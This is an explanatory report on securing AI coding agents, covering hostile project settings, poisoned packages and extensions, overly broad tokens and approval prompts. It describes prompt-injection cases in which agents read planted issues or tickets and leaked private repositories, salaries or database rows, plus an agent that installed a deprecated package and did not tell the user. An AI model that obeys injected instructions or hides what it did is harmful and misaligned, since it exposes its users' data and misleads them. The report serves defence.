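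Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes how Anthropic handled the flaw, which Tenable reported on 12 February 2026. The next day, an automated triage system classed it as a configuration issue, Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report with low severity. Anthropic later raised the severity to medium and confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix.

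The fixed action replaces the pull request's server file and Claude Code settings folder with the versions from the base branch, which is the branch the pull request would change. Claude Code can still read the proposed code, but it starts with settings the team already uses. Anthropic therefore treats an unmerged pull request's settings as untrusted on a build server, but not when a developer checks out the same branch on her laptop. The attack is easier on a build server because no dialog appears there, but the same settings are no more trustworthy on a laptop.

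NVD gives 1.0.74 as the first fixed version, while Tenable gives 1.0.78, so teams should use 1.0.78 or later. According to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), projects that follow a moving version label such as "v1" received the fix automatically, but those that had pinned a vulnerable version had to update. Adversa AI recommends pinning the action to an exact commit. This protects a project from a malicious update, but someone then has to watch for security fixes and change the pin.

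In May 2026, after Anthropic had released the fix, Adversa AI still described the attack on pull requests as working. Its advice to keep production credentials away from jobs that handle strangers' pull requests is sound regardless of version, because an agent in such a job may still run the pull request's tests or build scripts, which the fix does not replace.

### Approval tied to content, and settings out of a project's reach

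The most direct remedy for stale approval is to tie approval to the content of the settings. Mindgard proposes that when a user trusts a folder, the client should hash each settings file that can start a program and any scripts those files refer to. The client would recompute the hashes at the start of every session. If a hash had changed, the client would show the user the old and new text and who made the change, and would load the affected settings only after the user approved them.

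Immersive Labs recommends much the same, but concedes that some users will click through the prompts and that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes. Deciding what the hash should cover is a harder problem. Codex's check covers a hook's definition but not the script it runs, so an attacker can change the script without changing the definition.

Even a check that follows such references would miss some attacks. In Claude Code, Datadog's researchers used a project setting that determines where the operating system looks for programs. Claude Code runs Git automatically at startup, and the changed setting made it run a file from the repository instead. If the user had already approved the setting, a check limited to settings and the scripts they name could miss a later change to that file. A hash of the whole repository would catch the change, but would also require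 approval after every ordinary commit.

When a developer switches to a stranger's branch on her laptop, the client could keep using the settings from the branch she has already approved, as Anthropic's action does on a build server. This would avoid some prompts, because she would see one only if she wanted to use the new settings.

Adversa AI wants Claude Code to ignore allow rules in project files, along with the two settings that approve servers in advance, `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and `enabledMcpjsonServers`. The restriction would also have to cover the local settings file. Although this file is meant for one developer's preferences, a repository can include one, and Claude Code gives it priority over the shared project settings.

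These settings let a team share servers and permissions, a purpose Adversa AI overlooks when it maintains that nobody has a legitimate reason to commit them. Without them, each web-shop developer would have to approve the test command herself, which is a small inconvenience for a firm with a few stable projects. Developers can already impose the restriction on their own machines through Claude Code's managed settings, which override every settings file in a repository. An organisation can also distribute managed settings centrally.

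Settings files need the same operating-system write protection as instruction files to stop agents from rewriting them, and this protection should cover the settings of every agent on the machine. It must check which file a write will actually change, because a link can make a settings file look like a different file. In a later attack, Adversa AI used a disguised file copy to write hostile settings through such a link after the user had trusted the folder.

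Hashes and protected paths do not make a stranger's repository safe to open for the first time. There is no earlier version to compare hashes against, and any hostile settings are already in the protected files. Datadog Security Labs, whose parent company sells protection for coding agents, advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. It recommends that developers who would not run the script on their own machine open the project in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

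## How servers, plugins and extensions reach a developer's machine

Many project settings start a tool server with a command that names an npm package. The developer has usually never met the publisher. The registry may not have examined the package, and a later update can replace its code. Plugins and editor extensions arrive in much the same way.

Suppose the web shop's code-hosting server is an npm package. Its publisher uploads it to npm and may also list it in the public MCP registry. The registry stores a description and a link to the package or to a remote address, not the program itself. When a developer opens the shop's repository, her client downloads the package and its dependencies, then starts the server. If the settings don't specify an exact version, a later start may download a newer one. A plugin marketplace typically links to the publishers' repositories, while an extension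 marketplace stores the extension files. Editors often install new versions of extensions automatically.

### Names that anyone can claim

Developers can't reliably tell who published a package from a familiar name. MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025) describes a copy of Claude Code published on npm under a similar name. The security company Safety found it on 27 October 2025. The copy contained the real program and three extra files, which sent the user's prompts, conversations and login data to the attacker. It behaved like the original, and its npm page could link to Anthropic's real repository because npm doesn't check such links. The package had only 207 downloads when Safety reported it.

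Search results can also rank a fake extension above the real one. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, a fake extension for the programming language Solidity cost one developer $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025. It came from Open VSX, a public extension registry used by Cursor and several other editors. The fake copied the original's description and logo. It ranked fourth in the search results and the original eighth, probably because the fake had been updated more recently.

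Code editors have also recommended extensions whose names nobody owned. The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity inherited a list of recommended extensions from VS Code. Some of these did not exist on Open VSX, so anyone could register their names there. The security company Koi registered the name of a PostgreSQL extension and uploaded a harmless placeholder, which was installed at least 500 times. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since fixed the problem.

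The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, announced in *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) that the registry now checks extensions before publication for imitated names, exposed credentials and known malicious patterns, and holds suspicious uploads for review. These checks address the impostors described above, but they are less useful against a publisher who behaves well until people depend on the software.

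The npm package postmark-mcp was an early example of that among tool servers. It let agents send email through the Postmark service, but its publisher had no connection with the company. In September 2025 Koi reported that, after fifteen harmless versions, the publisher had added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing message to an outside address. The rug pull was in the program's code, so the tool's description did not have to change.

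### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker's code reached developers through the official Claude Code listing in Cursor's marketplace. According to the broadcaster CNA, Cursor said the modified extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected up to 5,000 users.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports the security company Phorion's analysis of the code. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension's file, even if the developer never used Claude Code. It added the attacker's key to the SSH keys allowed to log in to the machine, and opened a connection that let the attacker reach the machine from outside. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, so the attacker could tell which machines to target first.

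The remote login probably failed on most machines. Cursor said that turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension normally lacked, and Phorion found a programming error that often prevented this step on Macs. A Mac that already allowed remote login was still open to the attacker. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the scripts it left behind, so Cursor advised affected users to isolate the machine and use another computer to replace its credentials.

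Accounts differ on how the attacker published the extension. According to the Russian-language report *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), Cursor said that the attacker had uploaded it using access to Cursor's marketplace, yet it appeared under Anthropic's verified account. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) relays Microsoft's 30 October analysis. Anthropic had confirmed to Microsoft that nobody had breached its systems, and Microsoft knew of no malicious copies in its own marketplace or on npm. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor did not explain how the attacker got in.

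Phorion said it had found the file on Open VSX, which would mean a second registry was affected, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that the Open VSX version was not compromised. Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt its marketplace before reopening it, which fits an intrusion into the marketplace itself. If that is what happened, better protection of Anthropic's publishing account would not have prevented the attack, and a developer who checked the publisher's name would have seen the correct one.

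The accounts also differ on which versions and operating systems to check. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor Says Malicious Claude Code Extension on Its Marketplace Tried to Install* (2026) notes that Cursor's notice lists versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, while some reports mention only 2.1.313. Cursor's notice covers Windows and macOS, but Phorion found that the code could also install itself permanently on Linux. Developers who updated that day should therefore check for both versions on any of the three systems.

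### Agents that choose packages from memory

Developers increasingly let the agent choose which package to install. A request to "set up a GitHub MCP" doesn't name a package, so the agent may fill in a name it learned in training. Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow, found agents installing abandoned tool servers in this way and called the pattern MCPhantom. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a session in which the agent chose an old example server by Anthropic over GitHub's own. The example server's archived repository carries a notice that it will receive no further security updates.

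Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the server's name appears to have come from the model's training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package. Because of how the sessions were selected, the 98% does not measure how often agents make this mistake. The pattern appeared in several clients, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from three companies.

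Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these old servers. The worst is in one that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who injects instructions can make the server start any program instead of the browser, although the developer approved only web browsing. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. They offered to consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which would produce a warning but not stop an installation. Glow Labs knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

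The packages it counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, many of which may come from automated builds. Security tools can easily miss these servers. A client that starts one directly from npm leaves no entry in the project's list of dependencies, and the four flaws have no CVE numbers for a scanner to match.

Telling an agent to look up a package before installing it helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. In one session, an agent checked npm, learned that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that clients refuse deprecated servers or warn the user. He also recommends security products that check commands through hooks, which his employer's industry sells. A team can do part of this work without such a product by searching its settings for deprecated packages and switching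 to the server that each service's owner maintains.

### What changes between versions

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much tool servers change after publication. In August 2026, he copied the entire public MCP registry, which contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, he compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the previous version.

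Of these servers, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination differs, as when a publisher rewrites a description or moves a server to another host. Only 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved their remote address to a different host, so most of the silent changes must have been of another kind. Even a corrected description counts as a silent change, so the 40.6% figure is weak evidence of hostility. A new host deserves more attention because somebody else may now receive the agent's data, although the publisher may only have changed hosting companies. The protocol does not notify users in either case.

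The registry does not record changes to tool definitions, which are the changes that affect the model most. Its format has no field for these definitions, so none of the 72,606 records contains one. A publisher can therefore poison a tool's description without changing the registry entry, leaving detection to clients that hash the definitions themselves.

Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for eight types of weakness, using 31 text patterns. Such patterns do not show what a program will do with a value, so many matches are false alarms. To estimate how many, he checked 42 matches by hand for each of seven types. Precision is the share of these matches that he judged to be real weaknesses.

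| Type of weakness | Real, out of 42 | Precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | 39 | 0.93 | 0.81–0.98 |
| Token passthrough | 33 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Network access without a login | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| Fetching unchecked addresses | 30 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.83 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 | 0.25–0.53 |
| Overly broad access | 10 | 0.24 | 0.13–0.39 |
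| Command injection | 7 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.31 |

In total, 165 of the 294 matches were real, a pooled precision of 0.56. This figure weights every type of weakness equally, however common it is in the registry, so it cannot be used to correct the overall results. Kraishan instead multiplied the share of servers flagged for each weakness by the precision for that weakness. This lowered the estimated share of servers with at least one high-severity weakness from 11.14% to about 7.6%.

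Network access without a login accounts for most of that. The scanner found it in 9.57% of servers, or roughly 6.8% after correction. The estimate may be slightly low, because Kraishan found real problems in two of 120 files that the scanner had passed, and the correction does not account for these. One person did all the labelling, and nobody ran the servers to see whether an attacker could exploit them. The accuracy check did not cover tool poisoning, so the 7.6% does not measure how many servers deceive the model.

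Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. The changes may not have caused the weaknesses, because Kraishan found that large and old code bases produce more findings, and older projects have also had more time to change their descriptions. A project's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings, so popularity was a poor guide to safety.

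### Packages without a fixed version

A developer receives a server's next version automatically only if her settings allow it. To find out how often public projects allow this, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, analysed 2,660 GitHub repositories with at least two types of agent component, such as skills and server declarations. Of the 1,063 that configured MCP servers, 24.5% declared at least one package without pinning its version. Of all 2,660 repositories, 15.4% had a security exposure, which the researchers define as an unpinned server package or an overly broad advance approval of commands or tools.

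These rates do not describe software projects in general, because the researchers found repositories through topics, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which over-represent projects that advertise their agent tools, and excluded those that contained only an instruction file. Their main caution is that a declaration in a file is not evidence of harm. They did not check whether anyone's client loaded the server, what other restrictions applied to it, or whether a package became malicious.

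Such files are hard to read correctly, and the study's own scanner misread some of them. It counted certain approvals for the search command `find` as dangerous because `find` can start other programs, and a second program written to check the scanner made the same mistake. The researchers removed 62 findings after reading in Claude Code's documentation that these approvals do not cover that use.

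If a declaration doesn't pin a version, the npm launcher can reuse a copy already on the machine instead of downloading new code at every start. Two colleagues with identical settings may therefore run different versions of the same server. This makes an incident harder to investigate, because the repository does not show which version either of them ran.

### Plugin4Shell and the unverified commit

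Pinning a version protects a developer only if the client enforces it. The security firm AIR, which had earlier spread a test skill to thousands of agents, published *Plugin4Shell* on 17 September 2026. The paper describes a failure to enforce pinned versions in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

A careful plugin marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit, a saved state of its repository, and records that commit's hash. Git, the version-control program, calculates the hash from the commit's contents, so any change to the code changes the hash. To install the plugin, the client downloads the repository and uses Git to switch to the recorded commit. The affected clients did not then check which commit Git had selected.

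An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can exploit this by making the request return different code. In one variant, the attacker gives a branch a name that looks like a commit hash. The same Git request can accept either a branch name or a hash, so Git may select the attacker's branch. The marketplace still lists the reviewed commit, but the developer's machine runs the attacker's code. AIR says the clients could install the replacement automatically for users who already had the plugin.

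To prevent this, a client has to read the hash of the code it has checked out and compare it with the recorded one before anything runs. A marketplace can block the branch-name variant by accepting only repositories on hosts that forbid such names, such as GitHub. According to AIR, that would exclude hosts the clients officially support and would not stop the variant that affects Gemini CLI. AIR therefore tells users to update their clients. A firm that relies on pinned plugins should also confirm with the vendor that its version of the client makes the comparison, since a correct marketplace entry does not guarantee that the installed code matches it.

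The attack needs control of a repository that users already trust. AIR reports that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were hijacked through takeovers of the repositories behind them. The MCP registry may have a similar weakness. Kraishan found 2,548 servers whose listed repositories no longer resolve, and a stranger may be able to register some of those names again. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" refers to the number of people who use the four clients, not the number attacked. AIR also sells its own marketplace, which it says was not affected. It says this was the first supply-chain vulnerability in the field, but there were earlier cases, such as postmark-mcp.

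### What pinning, lockfiles, private registries and delays stop

Pinning a package to an exact version stops an update from arriving unnoticed. It would have kept users of postmark-mcp on a harmless version, and developers who had pinned their Claude Code extension to an earlier version would not have received the tampered one. But pinning does not protect someone who chooses a package that is already malicious, and it preserves any flaws in the chosen version until somebody changes the pin. A content hash is stronger than a version number because, if the client checks the hash, it can also detect a different file published under the same number. Neither method prevents the code on a remote server from changing.

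Even a pinned server may install new code through its dependencies, because its publisher often accepts a range of versions for them. Kapner and colleagues point out that controlling the dependencies requires a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, usually with a hash. A server that the client starts directly from npm normally bypasses the project's lockfile. The web shop could instead add the code-hosting server to the project as an ordinary dependency and have the client start the installed copy. The server would then also be visible to security scanners.

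With a private registry, a firm serves its developers only the packages it has approved. Open VSX's software is open source, and InfoWorld's *Eclipse hosts Visual Studio Code extensions marketplace* noted in 2021 that any organisation could use it to run an internal registry. A private registry protects against look-alike names and abandoned servers because agents can't get unapproved packages from it. It would also have protected a firm from the intrusion into Cursor's marketplace, unless the firm had copied the tampered version during those eleven hours. The protection fails if developers' machines can still download from the public registries. Somebody must also review new packages and pass on security fixes quickly, or developers will look for ways around the registry.

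A delay gives others time to discover a malicious version before a firm installs it. Even one day would have been enough to avoid the tampered extension, but not the false copy of Claude Code on npm, which had been available since August when Safety found it in late October. A delay also works only if somebody else installs the new version and notices the problem. It holds back security fixes too. A developer who waited two weeks to install OpenCode's fix for its sign-in flaw would have remained vulnerable during that time. Teams that delay updates therefore need a way to let urgent security fixes through early.

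## Excessive permissions and how to narrow them

Pinned and reviewed software can still bring hostile text to the model, as Sentry's own tool server did when it passed on forged crash reports. The harm this text can do depends largely on what the agent can access. Suppose a forged report leads the web shop's agent to try to copy the firm's payroll code into a public repository. If the agent's token covers only the shop's repository, the code-hosting service denies access to the payroll code and the attack fails. If the agent acts on the same report using the developer's usual token, which covers all the firm's private repositories, the attacker gets the code.

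The general remedy is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires.

### Where the excess comes from

An agent inherits much of its access from the developer's session. A client started from the command line normally receives that session's environment variables, including any keys in them. Haulos, in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, describes how a developer can therefore easily connect an agent to GitHub by putting a token in an environment variable and mentioning GitHub's command-line program to the agent. The agent can then do whatever the token allows, even if the developer only wanted to know why a build had failed.

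Developers also tend to create one token for all their work, because creating one for each repository takes more effort. Many tokens permit writing when the task requires only reading. Allow rules can also become too broad. A rule meant to let a harmless Git command run without approval may cover every Git command, including those that upload code. A rule for a server's tool usually covers any arguments, so permission to open pull requests in the shop's repository extends to every other repository the token reaches. Kapner and colleagues found such overly broad approvals in public projects. Servers also stay connected after the task that needed them. A database server added for a migration in March may still be available to an agent fixing the checkout page in June.

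### A public issue and a private salary

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows the harm one broad access token can do. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository and several private ones that held personal projects and information. Anyone on GitHub could open an issue in the public repository, so the researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent, which they called the "About The Author" injection.

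The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, connected to GitHub's official tool server, to look at the game's open issues. The model, Claude 4 Opus, went through the list until it reached the planted issue and followed the instructions in it. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request named the owner's private projects and disclosed a salary and a plan to move to South America.

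heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server, which could reach the private data because it worked on the user's account. Invariant Labs agrees that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, although it announced the finding as a critical vulnerability in it. Claude Desktop also asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. The attack therefore needed a user who approved the calls or had chosen "Always Allow", which Invariant Labs says many users do.

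In *GitHub MCP exploited*, an online discussion of the case, the commenter losvedir noted that GitHub offers fine-grained tokens that cover a single repository. A token limited to the game's repository would have given the agent nothing private to read. Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for many agents and recommends using its own product, Guardrails, to limit an agent to one repository per session. This lets a developer move between projects without changing tokens. But Guardrails checks only the calls that pass through it, so an agent could get around the limit by using the same token from the command line. GitHub enforces a token's own limits whichever program uses it.

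The same pattern appeared again in July 2026, when the security company Noma disclosed GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents automatically. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma's workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. A planted issue led the agent to put private content in its comment.

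The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers believe no code change can fix this, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured. Both descriptions are fair, because GitHub cannot guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in an issue, but an organisation can prevent a workflow that answers the public from accessing its private repositories.

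Attackers have tried such injections outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) observed attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. One attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment, which a browser does not display but the model reads. Microsoft advises treating any workflow that processes strangers' GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, tools for reading files, or a way to communicate externally.

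### Customer messages in a Supabase database

A similar case involved Supabase, a database service. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security firm General Analysis in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains a customer's instructions to the agent. The agent follows them, reading private data from elsewhere in the database and writing it into the ticket, where the customer can see it.

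The database had row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user may read or change. Pomerium, which sells access controls, explains that the customer could only create tickets and messages, a human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables, and the developer's coding agent connected through a role exempt from all the rules. The coding agent therefore had far more access than the employee who normally handled the same messages.

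Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer has reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security "remains fully enforced" in principle, but acknowledges that the server in this scenario ran with higher privileges. The database applied its rules correctly, but those rules did not restrict the server's role. Supabase had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions in the results, which it says reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

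Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the data of the live service. Development databases and anonymised copies are safer, though they make some bugs harder to find. For example, if a customer's unusual address crashes a web shop's checkout, artificial addresses may not reproduce the crash. Supabase acknowledges that many of its users build directly on their production database. These users would have to change the most to follow the advice, and they are the least prepared to do so.

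### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this attack.

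The third property is easy to overlook. An agent that can request a web page or load an image can put stolen data in the address it requests, and even a link the user clicks can carry data to an attacker. Willison argues that MCP makes the combination more likely because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can close a leak in its own product but cannot control which other tools a user connects. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

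The trifecta covers only theft, and an agent can do other damage, such as deleting a database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the last property. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the following within one session:

- **A**: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

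Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a database record. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, for instance by a person who approves the agent's actions.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C, but no private data, can still follow a stranger's instruction to make a harmful change. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

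Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but users must still decide which systems are sensitive. For a coding agent, the repository is almost always sensitive, because the firm will run whatever code ends up there. An agent that reads a crash report and edits the web shop's checkout therefore has all three properties, even without access to other repositories. Meta's example of an agent that works on internal code gives up property A by filtering out material from untrusted authors. That would not work for the web shop, because the agent's task is to respond to crash reports from strangers.

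Counting properties by session also misses attacks that continue across sessions, such as those using the agent's saved notes. Each session can appear to comply with the rule unless the developer treats the notes as untrusted. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a person may approve a harmful action without thinking.

### Scoring the web shop's servers

The table shows how the three properties apply to the web shop if both servers have honest publishers, the error tracker login is read-only, and only colleagues can write to the firm's repositories.

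| Connection | Untrusted content | Private data | A way to send data out or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tracker | Yes, reports from any visitor | Yes, details that customers typed | No |
| Code-hosting server | No, only colleagues' text | Yes, all the firm's code | Yes, issues, branches and pull requests, including in public repositories |
| Both in one session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who assessed each server separately could approve both, because the tracker has no way to send anything out and the code-hosting server holds no text from strangers. When an agent uses both in one session, an attacker's instruction can arrive through the tracker and the agent can follow it by publishing the firm's code through the code-hosting server. In Invariant Labs' test, a single server had all three properties because the public repository accepted issues from anyone.

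The developer must also count the client's built-in tools. If the agent's command line can read her home folder and reach the internet, it supplies both private data and a way to send that data out. The error tracker is then dangerous even with the code-hosting server disconnected. Tenet's attack through Sentry needed only an error tracker and a command line with this access.

### Narrower tokens and separate identities

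The web shop could give its agent a token that covers only the shop's repository and expires at the end of the day. The agent could then no longer reach the payroll code or post in a public repository. In its tool server documentation, GitHub similarly recommends granting the minimum permissions, using separate tokens for different projects, and replacing tokens regularly. Haulos mentions creating short-lived, limited tokens through a GitHub App, an identity separate from any person's account.

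An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. It does little against an injection, because the agent can act within seconds, while the token is still valid. Limiting the token to one repository does more against injection, but it is also more inconvenient, because the agent cannot search the firm's other projects for an example or make a change that spans two repositories. A developer who often needs the agent to do either may go back to her old token.

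OAuth scopes, which are named permissions attached to an access token, can also narrow access to a remote MCP server. GitHub (2026) says its remote server can request further scopes when the agent needs them, so a session can start with few. The developer may then see a consent page while she works. An injected instruction could trigger the same page, so she should refuse if a bug fix suddenly requires access to the organisation's settings. Scopes often permit a type of operation, such as work on repositories, without limiting which repositories it applies to, so the firm may still need to restrict the token to particular ones.

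GitHub's server also hides tools that exceed the scopes of an older "classic" token, which GitHub presents as a way to reduce clutter and errors. With fine-grained tokens, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API refuses calls that the token does not permit. The API's refusal protects the data, whereas hiding a tool does not stop an agent from using the same token from the command line.

An agent can also have its own account. The firm can then give it fewer permissions than the developer has, distinguish its actions from the developer's in the logs, and disable it without locking the developer out. The firm must manage the extra accounts and check its review rules, because if the agent's account opens a pull request, a rule that requires a second person's approval may accept approval from the developer who gave the agent the task.

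Tansive, which makes software for controlling agents, applied this idea to the Supabase scenario by creating a separate session for each role. The support role can use only the ticket and message tables. The developer role can use every table except the one holding tokens for other services. The operations role has privileged access but can't read tables with user data, because these might contain malicious instructions. The developer has to switch roles in Cursor as her task changes. The developer role also remains fairly broad, so malicious instructions in a ticket could still get the agent to access most of the database.

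These restrictions don't help if the agent can obtain the developer's own credentials. The security company Sophos describes a tool called nono that blocks an agent's access to sensitive files and keeps credentials out of its memory. The developer then has to arrange another way for the agent to use services that require credentials.

### Read-only modes, fewer tools and filters

In read-only mode, an agent can investigate the crash, but the developer has to open the pull request herself. This restriction would have prevented the public pull request in Invariant Labs' test and the reply in General Analysis's ticket. However, Supabase warns that private data can leak even in its read-only mode, because the agent still reads the data and may have another tool that can send it.

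The restriction also has to hold when the agent sends hostile input. Datadog Security Labs found that a crafted query could end the read-only mode of a tool server for the PostgreSQL database. A database account without write permission is more dependable, because the database rejects writes whatever the tool server does.

Connecting fewer tools burdens developers less than most restrictions do. GitHub (2025) explains that developers who wanted only to read files and pull requests once had to load 27 tools, but can now select just the two they need. Loading three to ten common tools instead of the default set reduces the context they occupy by about 60% to 90%, which makes the agent cheaper and faster. However, developers must change the configuration when the task changes. Supabase similarly lets users select groups of features and limit the server to one project. Disconnecting unused servers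 between tasks has the same benefit, if developers remember to do it.

GitHub's server also has a Lockdown mode, which shows the agent only text by people who have permission to change the public repository. It is meant to hide issues like the one Invariant Labs planted. But it also hides honest bug reports from outsiders, which are often the main reason a public project accepts issues, so an agent that sorts incoming reports would have nothing to sort. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) records a flaw in the mode. When several people shared one server over HTTP, it ran the Lockdown checks for all of them with the first user's credentials.

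To limit what an attack can leak, GitHub (2025) checks tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This takes almost no effort from the developer, but it protects only data that looks like a credential, so it would not have recognised a salary or a plan to move abroad.

### Misuse of permitted actions

Suppose the web shop adopts the narrow token, loads four tools and disconnects everything else. A forged crash report can no longer lead the agent to the payroll code, but it can still recommend a "fix" that removes a security check from the checkout page. The agent needs permission to edit that page, and any token that allows good edits also allows bad ones. Protection then depends on a colleague noticing the change in the pull request.

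Tansive's support role has the same weakness. It can use only two kinds of table, but an agent that answers tickets still has to read many customers' messages and write replies. A hostile ticket could lead it to copy another customer's message into its reply, using only the access that a support agent needs.

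## Approval prompts, automatic approval and sandboxes

A narrow token limits what an agent can do on the code-hosting service, but not what its commands can do on the developer's laptop. Clients have three controls for those commands. Approval prompts let the developer decide whether a proposed action should go ahead, automatic approval uses a second model to make that decision, and a sandbox restricts what a command can reach once it runs.

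### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Clients differ in when they ask the user for approval. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex by default lets its agent read files, edit the project and run local commands inside a sandbox, and requires approval only for actions that go beyond the sandbox's limits.

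Developers approve nearly all the prompts they see. By Anthropic's count in May 2026, Claude Code's users approved about 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they can have many reasons unrelated to safety.

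An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own files at stake, so developers on real projects may be more careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout a session, so they don't explain why testers refused less often later.

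Frequent prompts also lead developers to switch them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python or Node, which permitted almost everything because either can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

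Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. Such monitoring can catch an agent that slowly drifts from its task, but an injected command may finish running before anyone notices it.

### GhostApproval and the file named in the prompt

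Even a developer who reads every prompt depends on its accuracy. On 8 July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in six coding assistants. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a malicious repository in which what looks like a settings file is a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to a file elsewhere on the disk. The repository's README contains an instruction to change the settings file. In several of the tools, the prompt named the file in the project, but the edit changed the file the link pointed to, which could be the list of keys accepted for logging in to the developer's machine.

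In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a configuration file for the command line, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless-looking name. Some of the other tools changed the file before the developer could refuse.

| Tool | What the developer saw | Status on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
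| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the project file | Disputed; current versions warn about links |
| Cursor | A prompt naming the project file | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the project file | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged, no fix |

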